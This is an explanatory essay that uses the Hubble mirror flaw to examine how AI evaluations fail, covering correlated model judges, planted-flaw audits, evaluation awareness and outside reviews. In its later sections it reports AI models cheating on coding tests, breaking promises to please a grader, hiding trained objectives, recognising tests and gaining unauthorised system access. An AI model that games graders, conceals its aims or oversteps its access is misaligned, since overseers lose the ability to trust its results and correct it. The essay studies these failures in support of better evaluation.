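Even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.391 would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' "errors" are defensible readings. Human annotators were not fully independent either, and scored 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure across three datasets. But the judges also had their own bias toward answering "contradiction". That answer made up about half of their mistakes when all nine were wrong, although it was the right label for only 16.5 percent of items.

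Judges can also agree because they respond to the same superficial features. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) collected 105,600 evaluations from three judges. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed much less about individual responses (0.72). Sharing only the structure of a scoring guide restored 62 percent of their total agreement.

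Together, these results support the claim that many model judges share errors with the models they grade, but they provide less evidence about why. Shared training data is a plausible cause, but none of these experiments isolated it. Hossain and colleagues tested another possible cause by further training three small models to match preferred answers. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

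### A fault in the test materials

An evaluation can also be wrong simply because it was built incorrectly, which is closer to what happened to Hubble's null corrector. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes one such mistake in detail.

Ballı tested how well AI judges tell true answers from false ones in Turkish and English. For the Turkish test, a DeepSeek model wrote both answers. One judge, GLM, picked the true answer 64 percent of the time in Turkish, compared with 96 percent in English. The gap appeared with 50 items and again with 500. Ballı based an explanation on what GLM's makers had published about its training data, then ran a controlled experiment in which a Gemini model wrote the Turkish answers instead. GLM's score rose from 61 percent to 100 percent, which seemed to show that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing.

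Ballı then read the items and found that none of DeepSeek's supposedly false answers was usable: 81 percent began with a cut-off pleasantry such as "of course", 12 percent repeated the true answer, and the rest were other fragments. The software used one setting to limit the length of both the judges' verdicts and DeepSeek's answers. The limit was five tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is enough for a verdict of "A" or "B" but not for a sentence. Gemini's answers had come through a different part of the software, which didn't apply the limit. Once Ballı raised the limit for DeepSeek, GLM scored 100 percent on DeepSeek's answers too.

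The larger sample made the result more convincing without correcting the fault. Averaging more fringe photographs at Danbury would have done the same. The experiment with Gemini was a more useful check because it changed the faulty part, and the effect disappeared. Ballı at first blamed the wrong component, as Perkin-Elmer's engineers did when they saw curved fringes.

The fault made a sound judge look bad, the opposite of what happened with Hubble, and the judge didn't share the error. The case therefore doesn't support the claim about shared errors, but it does show that an evaluation can contain a gross error even when its result has been replicated, comes from a large sample and has a plausible explanation.

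### Training and testing with one grader

None of these experiments trained a model with a judge and then tested it with the same judge, which would be the closest parallel to using one null corrector both to guide the polishing of the mirror and to test it. Both steps are common, and Hossain and colleagues note that developers use judges' verdicts as a training signal. Such training should remove the mistakes that the judge penalises and leave those it approves, so a later test with that judge would show improvement whether or not the remaining mistakes were serious. These studies don't show how large the effect is in practice.

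*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, extends this concern to safety research. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. The agents' results would inform an assessment of whether the next generation of agents is safe to deploy. The paper argues that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

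One reason is that people may count correlated evidence as if it were independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each offering evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal). The ten papers are reassuring if treated as independent. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that the odds of scheming are even beforehand, that a model that isn't scheming always produces ten favourable papers, and that each paper has a 50 percent chance of coming out favourable if the model is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten favourable ones are 1,024 times less likely from a scheming model, and the chance of scheming falls to 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every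 paper comes out favourable regardless:

Ten favourable papers from a scheming model: 0.8 × (1/1,024) + 0.2 = 0.201

Chance of scheming: 0.201 / (1 + 0.201) = 0.17

The chance of scheming is then 17 percent, and more papers of the same kind would hardly lower it. Even if no paper contains a mistake, someone can still make one when combining their results.

Human research has the same weakness, because researchers share assumptions and reviewers overlook the same kinds of error. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents, which may share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data and the reward model that scored their work during training. They also expect training for human approval to leave the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice. These are arguments about a future research programme, and the paper doesn't measure how correlated the agents'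 work would be. The measurements from model judges make the concern more credible, though grading short answers is very different from writing research papers.

### Exact answers and running code

The most important objection is that many AI evaluations don't use a model judge. In a multiple-choice test, a program compares the model's choice with an answer key. In many coding tests, a computer runs the model's program and checks the output. If people wrote the key and the tests, there is no obvious way for a mistake the model learned in training to get into them. In that case the argument has little force, so it would be wrong to dismiss every AI benchmark because of Hubble.

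Exact reference answers can also be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid. An error in an answer key usually lowers the score of a model that gives the right answer. It raises a score only when the model makes the same mistake, which is more likely if a related model wrote the key.

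Running code is a strong check, but only on what the tests cover. If one model writes both a program and its tests, it can build the same misreading of the requirements into both, and the program will pass. A model can also cheat to pass the tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to do so in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks.

Many of the questions that matter most for safety also lack exact answers. A computer can check whether a program sorts a list correctly, but it cannot check in the same way whether anything learned from an experiment on a small model applies to a larger one, or whether ten reassuring papers rest on one assumption. People must judge such questions themselves or give them to a model judge, so the risk of shared errors remains.

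## Where the comparison fails and what independent checks can do

Hubble's designers could write down the correct shape of the mirror as a formula, so anyone with an accurate instrument could measure how far the glass was from it. Nobody has a formula for "safe" or "honest", and people disagree about borderline cases. A model can also be truthful about facts while misreporting its own work. To check whether a test of honesty works, evaluators have to try it on cases whose answers they already know.

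### Planted flaws

The inverse null corrector simulated a perfect mirror. AI researchers cannot build a model they know to be perfect, but they can plant a flaw in one and see whether auditors find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could uncover a language model's hidden objective. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in the reward model that scored its answers, and not to admit doing so. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

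That experiment tested one flaw in one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covered 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Each was trained into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using two methods to instil it and two to discourage confession. An AI agent then questioned each of the 56 models and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the agent could only converse with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent.

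The difficulty of finding a flaw depended on how the researchers had planted it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations. A flaw that arises by accident may resemble neither kind of planted flaw, so these success rates are a poor guide to how often auditors would find one.

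One known case was enough for Hubble because the reflective corrector added the same error to every mirror measurement. But how often an auditor misses a flaw depends on the flaw. When the AuditBench agent also received summaries from another automated auditor, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. It identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Evaluators therefore need to test auditors on many planted flaws, including the kinds that worry them most.

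Planted flaws also test whoever reads the evidence. Some AuditBench tools found accurate clues, but the agent did not benefit from them because it used the tools too little, could not tell the clues from noise or failed to form the right hypothesis. Perkin-Elmer's technicians similarly saw curved fringes but did not recognise them as evidence of a gross error. A drill with a deliberately misplaced lens could have shown the company whether its staff would recognise such an error.

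### Correcting a judge with human labels

Evaluators can also use known cases to correct a model judge's scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, adapted a formula that dates from 1978 and also serves to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. People first label a sample of answers as correct or wrong. The judge grades the same sample, which gives two rates: q₁, the share of correct answers that it passes, and q₀, the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the judge then passes a share p of a model's answers, the estimate of the model's true accuracy is:

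accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose that a judge passes 90 percent of correct answers and fails 70 percent of wrong ones, and that it passes 60 percent of a model's answers:

(0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The model's accuracy is 50 percent, and the judge's leniency accounts for the other ten points.

The size of the human sample limits the correction's precision. If people label 200 answers, half of them correct, to measure this judge's error rates, the corrected accuracy has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, however many answers the judge grades. If the same people instead graded 200 of the model's answers themselves, the margin would be about 7 points. With a judge that was right 95 percent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the corrected accuracy's margin would fall to about 3 points.

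Under the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a judge equally good at both kinds must be right at least 85 percent of the time to improve on human grading alone. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The method assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled sample and on the answers under test. Shared errors can make that assumption false. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying one set of error rates to two models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence.

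Some invented numbers show how. Model A is 70 percent accurate and unrelated to the judge, which passes 10 percent of its wrong answers. Model B is 65 percent accurate but is the judge's close relative, and the judge passes 40 percent of its wrong answers. The judge passes 95 percent of both models' correct answers. If evaluators measure the error rates on A and apply them to B, they get:

Judge's score for B: 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.758

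Corrected score for B: (0.758 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.77

B now appears to be 77 percent accurate, well ahead of A. Human labels for B's own answers would prevent this error, but they would not reveal a mistake that the human labelers and the judge both made, because the method treats the human labels as correct.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model takes its test as input and may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas measuring a mirror with an interferometer does not change the mirror's shape.

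Part of the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. This may produce a model that does what its developers want, or one that does what it predicts the grader will reward. The two models behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want, so an ordinary test cannot tell them apart.

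Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

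A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so further training had made the model much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. On the researchers' coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied.

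Some models recognised the researchers' own tests. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and wrote the code the user would prefer. The researchers picked such transcripts by hand, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

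This awareness can undermine many tests at once. Two teams may write different questions and use different judges, but a model that recognises both tests can pass both for the same reason, so more tests of the same kind won't solve the problem. One alternative is to use records of ordinary use. Comparisons like the one by Højmark and colleagues can also help, because they instil the belief through training instead of stating it in a prompt that the model might recognise as a test.

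### Why separate authors are not enough

The two warnings about Hubble's mirror were strong evidence because they came from instruments that did not contain the misplaced lens. Checks that depend on judgement are harder to separate so cleanly from one another.

Knight and Leveson showed this for computer programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence decision. The programs were good. On a million random inputs, six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times.

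Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. The programmers had worked separately, but some made equivalent mistakes, and some inputs exposed different mistakes in different programs.

Voting was still worthwhile. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a majority of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, 19 times fewer than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million.

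The experiment gives reason to doubt that AI judges from different companies make independent mistakes, but it can't show how strongly their mistakes are correlated. The programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, whereas AI judges often err on a tenth of cases or more. Unlike AI judges, the students also hadn't learned from largely the same text. Direct measurements of AI judges, such as Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent ones, are better evidence.

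Judges from different companies can also agree because they are right. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors built on Claude, GPT and Gemini models checked 40 runs by AI research agents for cheating, and all 120 verdicts were clean. That result would be expected from good auditors checking honest runs, but also from auditors that shared a blind spot. The researchers therefore tested the auditors on five runs in which an agent was known to have gamed its evaluation, and all three model families reliably detected it. This test was more informative than another 120 unanimous clean verdicts would have been, although five cases are a small sample. An auditor that catches only 55 percent of cheating would catch all five about one time in twenty.

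### How NASA repaired Hubble

Because nobody had disturbed the reflective null corrector, NASA's board could use it to calculate the mirror's error. Investigators also used the telescope's pictures to calculate the error independently, and the two results were practically identical. A mistake in measuring the corrector in Connecticut would have been unlikely to match a mistake in analysing pictures from orbit.

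Engineers then built the correction into a replacement camera. They also made COSTAR, a device the size of a telephone booth that put pairs of small mirrors into the path of the light to three other instruments. One mirror in each pair cancelled the main mirror's error. Two independent teams checked these mirrors. Engineers tested the whole device, then tested it again in a simulator that reproduced Hubble's fault. Two groups checked the simulator with different instruments. Astronauts installed the camera and COSTAR in December 1993 but did not alter the main mirror, which is still the wrong shape.

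Some AI faults are as easy to correct as the flaw in Hubble's mirror. The five-token limit that spoiled Ballı's Turkish test was one wrong setting, and raising the limit fixed the test. Developers can also copy a model and test it as often as they like.

But a flaw in a model's behaviour may have no single constant to correct, and it may appear only in certain situations. Training the model against the failures a test finds can also backfire. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may change what a model believes its grader rewards without changing what the model pursues. The next test would then show an improvement even though the flaw remained.

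Developers can at least preserve what an investigation would need, including old versions of the model, training data, graders and test records. Anthropic needed such records in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

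*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and staff noticed them only while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, so the search could have missed something that Claude tends to overlook in its own conduct. The search did find all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked.

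### Outside reviewers

At Perkin-Elmer, the contrary evidence stayed inside one division. An outside reviewer can bring such evidence to people with less reason to discount it, if the reviewer gets to see it.

METR's October 2026 review shows how much access matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

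The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples the company had withheld from the public version. They concluded from those examples that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

The reviewers still saw only the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who relies on a company's own account may also repeat any errors in the data behind it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought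 it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco doubt that better instruments alone will be enough. They argue that AI evaluations are subject to the same competitive pressures as the models they assess. Once a score matters, developers and models adapt to it, and it stops measuring what it was meant to. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran, but the essay warns that AI models can adapt without anyone telling them to.

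On this view, replacing a worn-out benchmark only delays the problem. The essay therefore proposes institutions that examine the tests, through periodic independent reviews and evaluators with different incentives. Benchmarks would expire unless someone revalidated them. The essay also cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring of AI systems after release was underdeveloped compared with testing beforehand.

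The essay ends with Hubble, but the mirror is a poor example of a measure that decays under pressure, because the reflective corrector was wrong when first assembled and just as wrong in 1990. The case better supports the institutions the essay proposes, and the essay could have made more of this. It mentions the lack of an effective independent cross-check but not the two instruments that showed signs of an error, which Perkin-Elmer discounted. An expiry date on the corrector's "certification" might have forced a second measurement.

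Even at such institutions, a reviewer who asks whether a benchmark still measures honesty must compare its results with something else, such as planted flaws, human labels or behaviour in ordinary use. The essay gives little detail on how to make that comparison. METR's reviewers could revise their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic had recorded the examples and let the reviewers see them.
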